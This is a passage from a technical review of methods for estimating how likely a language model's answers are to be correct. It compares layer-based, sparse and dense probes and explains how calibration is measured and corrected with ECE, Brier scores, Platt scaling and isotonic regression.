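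On a different tool-calling dataset, a forest on the layer cosines scored an average of 0.83 across six language models, compared with 0.78 for kernel recalibration and 0.88 for a forest on 20 principal components from every layer. On MMLU, the cosines scored 0.81 and kernel recalibration 0.79, while the best forest on a single late layer's hidden state scored 0.83. On both datasets, using one cosine per layer gave about half the improvement over kernel recalibration that the hidden-state forest gave. The methods scored nearly the same on summaries of scientific papers.

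Compression similarly weakens predictions of success for agents that take several steps to finish a task. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) fitted an L2 logistic regression to 28 summaries of how the hidden state moved during a coding task. It had a higher AUROC than a method based on output probabilities in only five of nine combinations of model and task. A regression on 64 principal components of the hidden states beat the one on the 28 summaries in eight of the nine.

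### Averaging layers with equal weights

EAGLE combines layers without fitting any weights. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) ask the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 9. They apply the output matrix to the last k layers at the position where the rating goes, then average the logits. They convert the averages for the ten digits into probabilities w₀ to w₉ and take the expected rating, Σ s · wₛ. Dividing by 9 gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

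When the last layer is confident but earlier layers are less certain, averaging their logits gives a more moderate prediction. For example, if the only possible ratings were 0 and 9, and one layer gave the 9 a probability of 90% while another gave it 50%, averaging their logits would give it 75%.

For Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, the expected rating from the last layer alone had an ECE of 0.188, and averaging across layers reduced this to 0.017. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.227 to 0.076. Qwen2.5-7B improved less on TriviaQA, from 0.305 to 0.221. The result also depends on the prompt, since Llama3-8B's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.017 to 0.136 when it had to explain its rating first.

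The rankings are much weaker than the calibration figures suggest. On TriviaQA, Llama3-8B has an ECE of 0.017 but an AUROC of only 0.615. On MMLU, its ECE is 0.004 and its AUROC 0.551, so the score is close to a constant set at the model's average accuracy. On GSM8K, Xiao and colleagues found that both AUROC and ECE were best when they averaged layers near the end of the network. On TriviaQA, they compare one layer with several only by ECE, so it is unclear whether averaging improves the ranking there. They also tuned EAGLE's settings on labelled questions, so the method is not entirely label-free.

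### Reading confidence from one intermediate layer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, use an even simpler signal. They keep the model's final answer but take as its confidence the probability that an earlier layer would assign to that answer. They tested this on MMLU questions in 15 languages and on Belebele, a reading test with 122 language variants.

On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other 14 languages. In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best at a layer after 24 of 32 and then worsened. Zhou and colleagues suggest that English-centred training specialises the last layer for English. The pattern fits this explanation, but they did not retrain a model to test it.

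The table gives averages over languages on MMLU for Llama and for Aya, a model designed for many languages. The third row averages all the layers that were better calibrated than the final layer on validation questions. LACE chooses those layers separately for each language. Recalibration uses isotonic regression, and AUROC is measured before recalibration.

| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Recalibrated | AUROC | Aya ECE | Recalibrated | AUROC |
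|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.202 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.092 | 0.683 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.667 |
| Average of better layers | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.686 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.031 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.035 | 0.684 |

On Llama, an earlier layer improves both calibration and ranking, so it provides information that the last layer's confidence lacks. On Aya, the best single layer ranks answers slightly worse than the last layer. Its apparent advantage came only from the level of its scores, and after recalibration its ECE is worse too.

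LACE's recalibrated figures also benefit from a separate curve for each language, while the last layer is recalibrated with one curve for all languages. Accuracy on Llama ranges from 61% in English to 23% in Chinese, so separate curves alone could account for part of the difference. A fair test would recalibrate the last layer by language too.

### What learned weights add

A fixed average works only if its inputs are already on a probability scale, as token probabilities and self-ratings are. A BERTScore of 0.6 at layer 20 can't be read as a probability until a classifier has learned from labelled calls how often similar calls were right. Learned weights can also reduce the influence of noisy layers, or make agreement at some layer lower the confidence score.

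Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama's 33 layer-by-layer confidences to choose which layer to use for each written answer. The regression was not given the language. On maths problems in eight languages, ECE averaged 0.355 with the last layer, 0.242 with the best fixed layer and 0.193 with the learned choice. LACE, which was given the language, scored 0.191. On general-knowledge questions, the learned choice barely improved on a fixed layer (0.235 against 0.242). It also worsened calibration in English on both datasets, with ECE on the maths problems rising from 0.148 at the last layer to 0.201.

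This regression picks one layer instead of turning all 33 confidences into one probability, so it isn't a direct counterpart to MICE. None of these papers compares MICE with EAGLE or with a single intermediate layer on the same answers. The closest evidence for what weighting adds is the MICE ablation. In a linear model, weighting improved slightly on recalibrated raw confidence. The gain was larger in a forest, but mostly on tools in its training data.

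## Sparse and dense probes compared

MICE has so few features that a sparsity penalty would have little to remove. The other systems start with hundreds to more than a million candidate features. Whether they need a sparse probe depends on how well a dense probe would do on the same data, and most of their papers don't report that. The table gives the toughest comparison for each system.

| System | Signals | Candidates | Kept | Labelled examples | Penalty | Strongest comparison |
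|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Linear Lens (Llama-3.1-8B) | Likelihoods of hidden-state changes | 126,976 | At most 100 | About 11,200, plus 99,842 for the layer models | Elastic net | Raw neurons, also sparse |
| Trajectory features (32-layer model) | Path geometry and MSP | About 640 | Not reported | 8,000 | Elastic net or L1 | Dense network on all hidden states |
| H-neurons (Gemma-3-4B) | CETT of feed-forward neurons | 348,160 | About 35 | 2,000 answers | L1 | Equally many random neurons |
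| H-neuron replication | CETT of feed-forward neurons | 348,160 | 2 to 9 | At most 2,000 per dataset | L1 | Neurons ranked highest by L2 |
| Citation neurons (Qwen2.5-32B) | CETT of feed-forward neurons | 1,769,472 | 30 to 224 | About 12,000 references | Elastic net | Shuffled labels |
| Seven-task probes (Qwen 2.5 7B) | One layer's hidden state | 3,584 | Varies with the penalty | Seven datasets | L1 | L2 on the same hidden states |
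| MICE | Layer similarities and raw confidence | 28 or 32 | All | 1,500 | L2 | Random forest on the same features |

Only the seven-task study compares how well L1 and L2 probes perform on identical inputs, and within a task the two ranked answers about equally well. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* reports that its sparse probe matched or beat a dense network in just over half of the cases, but the network received the hidden states, so sparsity wasn't the only difference. Cavus and colleagues fit an L2 probe to the same 348,160 neurons but reported only which neurons had the largest weights, not how well the probe ranked answers. Gao and colleagues mention a small advantage for L2 only in their code notes.

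The citation study tried a dense probe on hidden states but not on the neurons. The Bayesian Linear Lens has no dense probe for comparison, because its raw-neuron baseline goes through the same filter and elastic net. The lens also needs far more labels than the elastic net alone would. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* reports fitting the layer models on MMLU's separate training set of 99,842 questions.

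### When sparsity should help

The theoretical argument for L1 concerns how many labels a probe needs as the number of irrelevant features grows. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves two results about this. For the first, suppose that a logistic model using only r of the n features predicts well. L1-penalised logistic regression can get within ε of that model's log loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is of the order of

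(log n) · polynomial(r, K, 1/ε, log(1/δ))

where K limits the size of the r weights and held-out data determine the penalty strength. Log loss depends on the probabilities themselves, so the guarantee covers more than the ranking.

Under this bound, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate signals. Gemma-3-4B has 97 times as many feed-forward neurons as Qwen 2.5 7B has hidden-state coordinates, but the natural logarithm of the count rises only from 8.2 to 12.8. The larger set would therefore need about 56% more labels if everything else stayed the same.

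The second result concerns rotation-invariant methods, whose predictions stay the same if one rotates all the training and test data together. These include L2-penalised logistic regression, support vector machines, ordinary neural networks and regressions on principal components. Rotating the weight vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares, which the L2 penalty uses, is still 1. The sum of absolute weights, which the L1 penalty uses, rises from 1 to 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours weight vectors that lie along the axes.

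Ng proves that for every rotation-invariant method there is a problem on which it needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε to reach an error rate of ε, where n is the number of features. In that problem, the label depends only on whether a single feature exceeds a threshold. A rotation-invariant method treats all directions alike, so it has to search all n dimensions for the right one.

Ng's simulations show the same contrast. With 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 classifier's error rate stayed low as the total number of features grew to 1,000, while the L2 classifier's quickly approached 50%. With many features, L1 also did better when three were relevant and when each mattered half as much as the one before it.

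Neither bound shows whether L1 or L2 is better for confidence scores. The lower bound is a worst case, and predicting correctness may be much easier for L2 than Ng's single-feature problem. The upper bound grows with r, so L1 loses much of its advantage if hundreds of neurons matter. Internal signals also overlap heavily, and the random-neuron results suggest that many of them carry some information about correctness, so few of the candidates may be irrelevant in Ng's sense.

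### When it should hurt

Sparsity hurts performance when a signal is spread thinly over many coordinates. Suppose that 1,000 independent coordinates are normally distributed, and that their means for right and wrong answers differ by 0.05 standard deviations. One coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.51. With equal weights, 50 coordinates give 0.60, 200 give 0.69 and all 1,000 give 0.87.

L1 selection among these coordinates would also be unreliable. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the standard error of each difference is 0.045, almost as large as the difference itself. An L2 probe would have noisy weights too, so it would fall short of 0.87, but it would keep all the coordinates.

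A strong signal can also be hard for a sparse probe to use if it doesn't line up with individual neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* why this is more likely in the hidden state than in the feed-forward block. The block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. The coordinates of the hidden state have no comparable role, so a concept can lie along any direction. Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect sparsity there, apart from quirks of training.

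This makes L1 a more natural choice for H-neurons than for hidden-state probes, so it is a little surprising that L1 performed well within tasks in the seven-task study. One possible explanation is that the coordinates all rise and fall together, so a small subset can stand in for the rest.

### Varying the number of neurons

A k-sparse probe directly limits the number of nonzero weights to k. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes on the feed-forward neurons of seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to predict more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or a word's part of speech. They first kept the neurons whose average activations differed most between the two classes. Then they fitted a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights and refitted, gradually reducing k from 256 to 1. For small k, they also used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal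 subset of the neurons kept in the first step.

Some properties, such as French text or Go code, had a neuron that seemed dedicated to them. Setting a single French neuron to zero increased the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. Other properties needed a combination of neurons. For example, three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word pairs in the test.

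If a probe does badly with one neuron and well with ten, the model may be storing one concept across ten shared neurons, or the concept may be a mixture of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues note that the probe's performance alone can't distinguish these cases. The concept of a wrong answer could easily be a mixture, because a model can fail to recognize an obscure name, misread a question or make an arithmetic error. The study didn't test correctness, so the number of neurons it found for French or Go doesn't show how many a confidence score needs.

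### Sparse-autoencoder features

If individual neurons are poor inputs for a sparse probe, one can try to learn better ones with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, so an L1 probe should need only a few of them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on the raw hidden state, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and mainly Gemma-2-9B. The researchers kept the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the classes and fitted an L1 logistic regression to them. The hidden-state probes used L2 logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees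 and a small neural network.

To imitate a practitioner's choice, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation AUROC on each dataset, once with the autoencoder probes available and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets when these probes were available. Average test AUROC was slightly lower with the autoencoder probes available.

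They expected sparsity to help more in harder conditions, but it brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. They also compared an autoencoder probe directly with L2 logistic regression when up to half the training labels were flipped at random, and the autoencoder probe was no better.

One exception was a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in a sample. On those sentences, a classifier using one autoencoder feature matched the vote most often, followed by the 128-feature probe and then L2 logistic regression. The very sparse probe may have had too little flexibility to learn the labelling errors. If so, sparsity would be useful for correctness labels, which often come from an imperfect automatic judge. But the researchers had noticed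 this feature because it seemed to differ from the labels, so the test wasn't neutral.

The autoencoder may be responsible for part of the disadvantage. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features were known. Dense L2 probes on the activations had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88 (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected). An autoencoder can thus fail to recover sparse features fully even when the data consist of them. Kantamneni and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against current autoencoders more than against L1.

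*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. It used an L1 penalty on autoencoder features and an L2 penalty on raw activations, but found no difference in performance when the penalty was changed from one type to the other.

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to detect hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B. They scored each of 131,072 features by how far it pushed the model towards the wrong answer's token and away from the right answer's token. They then fitted an L1 logistic regression to the top 100, which outperformed their baselines on two datasets. As with the Bayesian Linear Lens, a filter had already removed more than 99.9% of the candidates, so the result is weak evidence for the L1 penalty itself.

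### Boosted trees on differences between layers

A probe can also be compact without being sparse or linear. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) used a softmax to turn each layer's hidden state into a probability distribution. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, for every ordered pair of layers. This gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 features for a 32-layer model, compared with 4,096 coordinates in one of its hidden states. Their classifier used boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

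The table gives the difference between this method and a linear probe on hidden states, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour the trees. The sign of the Brier difference is reversed so that higher is better. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a score singles out errors.

| Model | AUPRC, same task | Brier, same task | AUPRC, new task | Brier, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
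| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +4.88 | +2.86 | +21.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +1.52 | +0.95 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +3.38 | +1.35 | +4.28 |

The linear probe ranked errors slightly better on the task it was trained on and slightly worse on new ones. This fits the idea that summaries discard some detail that is useful only on the original task. The trees had better Brier scores throughout, but Badash and colleagues didn't recalibrate either method. The 21-point gap on Llama suggests that the linear probe's probabilities were far off on new tasks, since always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Recalibration might close much of that gap, but it would require labels from the new task.

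Both methods were also trained on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested on a version with weights compressed to 4 bits. Average AUPRC was 0.820 for the trees and 0.800 for the linear probe. Their Brier scores, converted back to the usual scale where lower is better, were 0.63 and 0.68. After compression, both methods still ranked errors to some extent, but neither output was usable as a probability.

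The comparison changes the features and the classifier together, so it can't show whether the trees' nonlinearity was necessary. An elastic net on the same 1,024 divergences would be easy to fit and would help answer that question.

### Labels and fitting time

The best theoretical reason to use a sparse probe is that it should need fewer labels, but this has little experimental support. Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit with scarce data, though they tested autoencoder features instead of neurons. None of the studies of correctness plots L1 and L2 performance on the same neurons against the number of labels. L1 could still have a large advantage with 200 labels and 348,160 candidates, but there is much less reason to expect one with 10,000 labels and one layer's hidden state.

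Dense probes tend to be faster to fit than sparse ones. The best L2 weight vector is always a weighted sum of the training examples, so software can solve for one coefficient per example instead of one weight per feature. For Gao and colleagues' classifier, that would reduce the number of unknowns from 348,160 to 4,000. L1 can't use this shortcut. Dakhmouche and colleagues filtered their candidates first because L1 fitting is computationally demanding. The activation-monitoring study used a stopping tolerance ten times looser for L1 than for L2.

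Searching over penalty strengths and refitting on resampled data multiply the computation needed for a sparse fit. Memory is a problem for both kinds of probe. At four bytes per number, the H-neuron training data take up 5.6 gigabytes, while the activations of 1,769,472 neurons for 12,000 references take up 85 gigabytes. Still, the researchers had already collected these activations, so a dense baseline would have taken little extra work.

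### Running cost and storage

Sparsity saves almost no computation once a probe is in use. The language model has to run anyway, and an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion operations per token. A dense probe on all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B adds about 0.9 million operations per answer, or 0.006% of the operations the model performs for one token.

Storage is a better argument for sparse probes. Saving all the neuron values for later audits or refitting takes 1.8 megabytes per answer, or 1.8 terabytes for a million answers, while saving only 100 selected values per answer takes 0.4 gigabytes per million. However, the 100 saved values would be of limited use for refitting if the new fit selected different neurons.

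Using a probe instead of sampling many answers saves more computation than making the probe sparse. Dakhmouche and colleagues had four models answer TriviaQA questions and then judge their own answers, and fitted a sparse probe to the activations. Its AUROC was between 0.871 and 0.896. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored between 0.791 and 0.835. The probe had the advantage of labelled training data. A dense probe would also avoid the repeated sampling.

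### Ease of audit

A list of 35 neurons is easier to inspect than 348,160 weights, but a short list can still be misleading. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. Across a large body of text, however, fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The probe's test data contained too few section titles to reveal this.

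Autoencoder features are easier to label than neurons, and researchers have used them to find faults in datasets. In a collection of human-written and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. The researchers made the same discovery with a dense probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. An auditor can check a dense confidence score in the same way, by reading the answers it rates highest and lowest.

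Sparse probes make some checks simpler. It is practical to plot all 35 features of an H-neuron classifier, test each for sensitivity to answer length or topic, and calculate exactly how much each contributed to a given score. These checks apply only to the classifier in use, and refitting it may select different features.

### Robustness to new tasks

Sparse probes can be less robust to changed inputs than dense ones, even though using fewer features might be expected to reduce reliance on accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as translated text, and the autoencoder probes often lost more performance than L2 logistic regression. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. When such a feature fails, a sparse probe that relies on it has few other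 features to compensate.

Choosing features by their role in the computation may work better than choosing them by sparsity. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks for which researchers had already identified some of the model's intermediate results. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two limits. They located the part of the hidden state that holds an intermediate result, copied it into runs on other questions, and checked whether those runs then produced the model's original answer. If they did, the team predicted that the answer was right.

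On altered versions of the tasks, such as prices in lira instead of dollars, this method improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier approaches, including ordinary probes. It needs a known mechanism and several extra runs of the model for each answer, so it isn't a general replacement for a probe. The relevant parts of the hidden state were learned directions, which an L1 penalty on neurons isn't designed to find because it selects single coordinates.

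### Use in practice

No documented deployment uses any of the sparse scores in the table for purposes such as showing users a confidence level or deciding which answers a person should check. Their papers report experiments on open models with benchmark questions or, for citations, prompts written for the study. It is therefore unknown what it would take to keep a sparse probe working as the model is updated and users' questions change.

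## How the scores are checked for calibration

Penalties, class weights and a shortage of labels can all distort the probabilities that a logistic regression produces. A score that was accurate on one set of questions can also be far off on another. If developers set aside enough labelled answers, they can detect most of these problems and correct some of them with simple formulas.

### Dividing the labelled answers

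Labeled answers have four uses: selecting the features and the penalty strength, fitting the weights, fitting a recalibration curve, and testing the finished score. Using the same answers for two of these can make noise look predictive and probabilities too extreme, as described for the Bayesian Linear Lens.

With 3,000 labelled answers, a developer might use 600 for selection, 1,200 for fitting, 400 for recalibration and 800 for testing. Regression with an L1 penalty selects features and fits their weights in one step, so the developer can instead pool the 1,800 answers for selection and fitting and choose the penalty by cross-validation within that pool. Any separate filter, such as one based on F-values, must then be rerun in each fold.

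When a dataset is split for training and testing, related answers should stay in the same group. Otherwise, a probe could do well on the test because it was trained on other versions of the same conversations. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, kept items with shared content together because several of their datasets contained many versions of one conversation.

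A test is also less reliable if its answers influenced the design. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecasts of news events would turn out right. For their main model, they tried 756 combinations of 36 layers, seven positions in the model's reasoning and three ways of combining tokens. Their published comparison of these combinations uses the test questions, and the probe they adopted comes from the layer that did best there, so its results may be slightly too good. For two other models, they used separate validation questions to choose the probe.

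### From a reliability diagram to ECE

A reliability diagram groups the test answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Sarfati and colleagues drew this diagram for their main model's own stated confidence. The points were close to the diagonal when confidence was below 0.5, but well under it when confidence was higher. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44% of the time. A single number would not show that the problem was limited to confident forecasts.

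ECE summarises the distances from the diagonal. Here is an invented test set of 200 answers.

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 10 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.0100 |
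| 0.8–1 | 80 | 0.92 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.0480 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0855. More than half of it comes from the top bin, where the score is 12 points too high. The low scores are too low, so the scores are too spread out overall. With a single bin, these errors would partly cancel, and the ECE would be only 0.03, the difference between the average confidence of 0.68 and the overall accuracy of 0.65.

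The Brier score should accompany ECE, because a score with no information can have an ECE near zero. Sarfati and colleagues preferred it for comparing their probes for this reason. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain how the Brier score and log loss each split into two parts. The calibration error is the part that the best possible recalibration would remove, and the refinement error is what would remain. If every answer in the example has its bin's average confidence, then

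Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/n) · accuracyₖ · (1 − accuracyₖ)

which is 0.009 + 0.204 = 0.213. A constant score of 0.65 would get 0.228. Perfect recalibration would therefore improve the example's Brier score by only 0.009, and any further improvement would require better signals.

Log loss can replace the Brier score when confident errors are especially harmful. A wrong answer scored at 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total but 4.6 to the log loss total, and a wrong answer scored at exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite.

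A developer should also report a measure of ranking, such as AUROC or AURC. In the example, AUROC is 0.68.

### How much of an ECE is noise

Even a perfectly calibrated score has an ECE above zero in a finite test. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, six or eight of them may be right by luck, and ECE counts either result as a gap. Luck in different bins doesn't cancel, because ECE adds absolute values. With n answers spread equally over K bins, and accuracy a in each bin, the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated score is approximately

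0.8 · √( K · a(1 − a) / n )

The table gives this chance level at 70% accuracy.

| Test answers | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An ECE of 0.05 could therefore easily arise by chance with 500 answers and ten bins, but would be clear evidence of miscalibration with 10,000 answers. Using fewer bins reduces the upward bias in ECE but lets more errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. For the invented test set, the chance level is about 0.05, so the observed 0.086 suggests real miscalibration but probably exaggerates it.

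Sarfati and colleagues used a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for each measure. They had several answers to each question, so they drew questions at random with replacement, pooled all the answers to those questions, and recalculated the measure. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Drawing individual answers would have made the interval too narrow, because repeated attempts at one question tend to be right or wrong together.

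A bootstrap interval for ECE will almost never include zero, even if the score is perfectly calibrated, because ECE can't be negative and resampling adds noise. A simulation is a better test. The developer treats the scores as true probabilities, so an answer scored at 0.8 counts as right in 80% of the simulated runs, and calculates ECE for each run. If the real ECE is higher than the simulated ECE in nearly all the runs, the scores are miscalibrated.

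### What fitting does to the probabilities

At the best value of the intercept b, the derivative of the log loss with respect to b is zero. For an intercept without a penalty, this gives

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

so the average probability equals the accuracy on the training data. This equation fixes the average but not the spread, and the scores can still be too close together or too far apart.

Too many features for the number of labels push scores too far apart. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove this for logistic regression without a penalty, even when a logistic model really did generate the labels. They assume normally distributed features and let the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together. Among answers with a score p above 0.5, the share that are right then falls short of p by about

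Cₚ · d/n

when d/n is small, where Cₚ is a positive number that depends on p. Doubling the number of labels roughly halves the overconfidence. Simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples closely matched the theory. In the extreme case of perfectly separable training answers, the scores go all the way to 0 and 1.

The reason is that random errors make the weights larger overall without making them more accurate. Suppose that two features are uncorrelated, with variance 1 among right answers and among wrong ones, and that half the answers are right. The ideal weights w* are (2, 0), but the fitted weights w are (2, 1) because the second feature seemed useful by chance. In the model that Berta and colleagues analyse, calibration requires multiplying the log odds by

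(w · w*) / (w · w) = 4/5 = 0.8

An answer scored at 0.90 has log odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.76, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85, so answers scored at 0.90 are right only 85% of the time.

A penalty counteracts this but can overcorrect. If it halves both weights to (1, 0.5), the same answers score 0.75, although 85% of them are still right. The scores are now underconfident, and multiplying the log odds by 1.6 would calibrate them. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) reports both effects for L2-penalised logistic regression, which was overconfident under a weak penalty and underconfident under a strong one.

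These analyses don't cover L1. An L1 probe tends to keep features that look more useful in the training data than they are, which favours overconfidence, but it also shrinks their weights, which favours underconfidence. Either effect could be larger, so a developer has to measure the net effect.

The calibration slope does this. On held-out answers, one fits a logistic regression whose only input is the log odds of the score p:

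log( P(right) / (1 − P(right)) ) = α + β · log( p / (1 − p) )

A perfectly calibrated score has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. The intercept measures whether the scores are too high or too low overall. For the invented test set, α is about 0.15 and β is about 0.53, so the scores' log odds are nearly twice as spread out as they should be.

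The slope is useful only on held-out answers. On the training data of an unpenalised regression it is always 1, because fitting already sets the weights to the scale that minimises log loss. With a penalty it is above 1, because the penalty keeps the weights below that scale. A developer who checked only training answers would therefore never find overconfidence.

### Correcting for class-balanced training

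The H-neuron classifier was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the trajectory probe used class weights to the same effect. Their scores therefore reflect an error rate of 50%. Bayes' rule can correct the scores if the true error rate is known.

Let π be the true error rate, x an answer's internal signals and q the probability of an error from the balanced probe. The true odds of an error are

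P(wrong | x) / P(right | x) = P(x | wrong) / P(x | right) · π / (1 − π)

In balanced data, the last factor is 1, so a well-fitted balanced probe estimates the ratio of the other two terms:

q / (1 − q) = P(x | wrong) / P(x | right)

Substituting this into the first equation and taking logarithms gives

corrected log odds = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( π / (1 − π) )

The correction adds the log odds of the true error rate to the log odds of the balanced score. At a 10% error rate, it adds log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. A balanced score of 0.5 has log odds of 0, so the corrected log odds are −2.20, which corresponds to an error probability of 0.1.

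| Balanced error score | Corrected, 10% error rate | Corrected, 25% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

If a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores an answer as 90% likely to be wrong, but the actual error rate is 10%, that answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The correction adds the log odds of the actual error rate to the log odds of the score. If errors made up some other share of the training data, it also subtracts the log odds of that share.

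The correction moves every answer's log odds by the same amount, so it can't fix a wrong slope. It also assumes that right answers have the same distribution of signals in training as in use, and that wrong answers do too. The H-neuron training data break this assumption because they leave out questions that the model answers inconsistently, so the H-neuron classifier would still need recalibration on ordinary answers after the correction.

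### Choosing the penalty

Choosing the penalty by AUROC or AURC ignores calibration. Multiplying all the weights and the intercept by ten leaves the ranking, and therefore both metrics, unchanged, but turns a score of 0.6 into 0.98. The search for the trajectory probe's settings minimised AURC, so it did not favour settings with accurate probabilities.

Accuracy is a similarly weak check on calibration. Clarté and colleagues compared two L2 strengths, one chosen to minimise classification error and the other to minimise log loss. The two gave nearly the same test error and test loss, but in most conditions the model tuned on log loss was much less overconfident. It was more overconfident than the other model when there was a lot of noisy data, and slightly underconfident when there was very little data.

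Choosing the penalty strength by log loss is also a compromise, because calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minimums at different strengths. Berta and colleagues propose choosing the penalty that minimises refinement error and fixing calibration afterwards. To do this, one fits the probe at each candidate penalty, rescales its log odds on validation answers, and picks the penalty with the lowest log loss after rescaling. In their theoretical model of L2-penalised logistic regression, this lowered the final log loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% under other conditions.

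The gains were less clear when the authors trained trees and neural networks on small datasets, and they warn that the method can overfit a small validation set. With only 200 validation answers, ordinary log loss may be safer. Either way, the developer should recalibrate the chosen probe on separate answers.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling corrects scores with the regression used for the calibration slope. It fits α and β on the recalibration answers, then replaces each score with the probability from the fitted equation. In the invented test set, 0.92 becomes 0.81 and 0.15 becomes 0.32. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fits only β and keeps α at 0, so it can't correct scores that are too high or too low overall.

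Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It sorts the recalibration answers by score. Wherever accuracy drops as the score rises, it merges neighbouring answers into a group and gives the group its average accuracy, repeating this until no drops remain. The result is a step function.

Isotonic regression's flexibility helps when the reliability diagram has an unusual shape, such as good calibration below 0.5 and overconfidence above it. It also makes testing on new answers essential. Fitting and testing on the same 200 answers in the invented test set would reduce the ECE from 0.086 to about 0.013 with Platt scaling, and to exactly zero with isotonic regression. Accuracy already rises from bin to bin, so the isotonic curve would reproduce each bin's accuracy.

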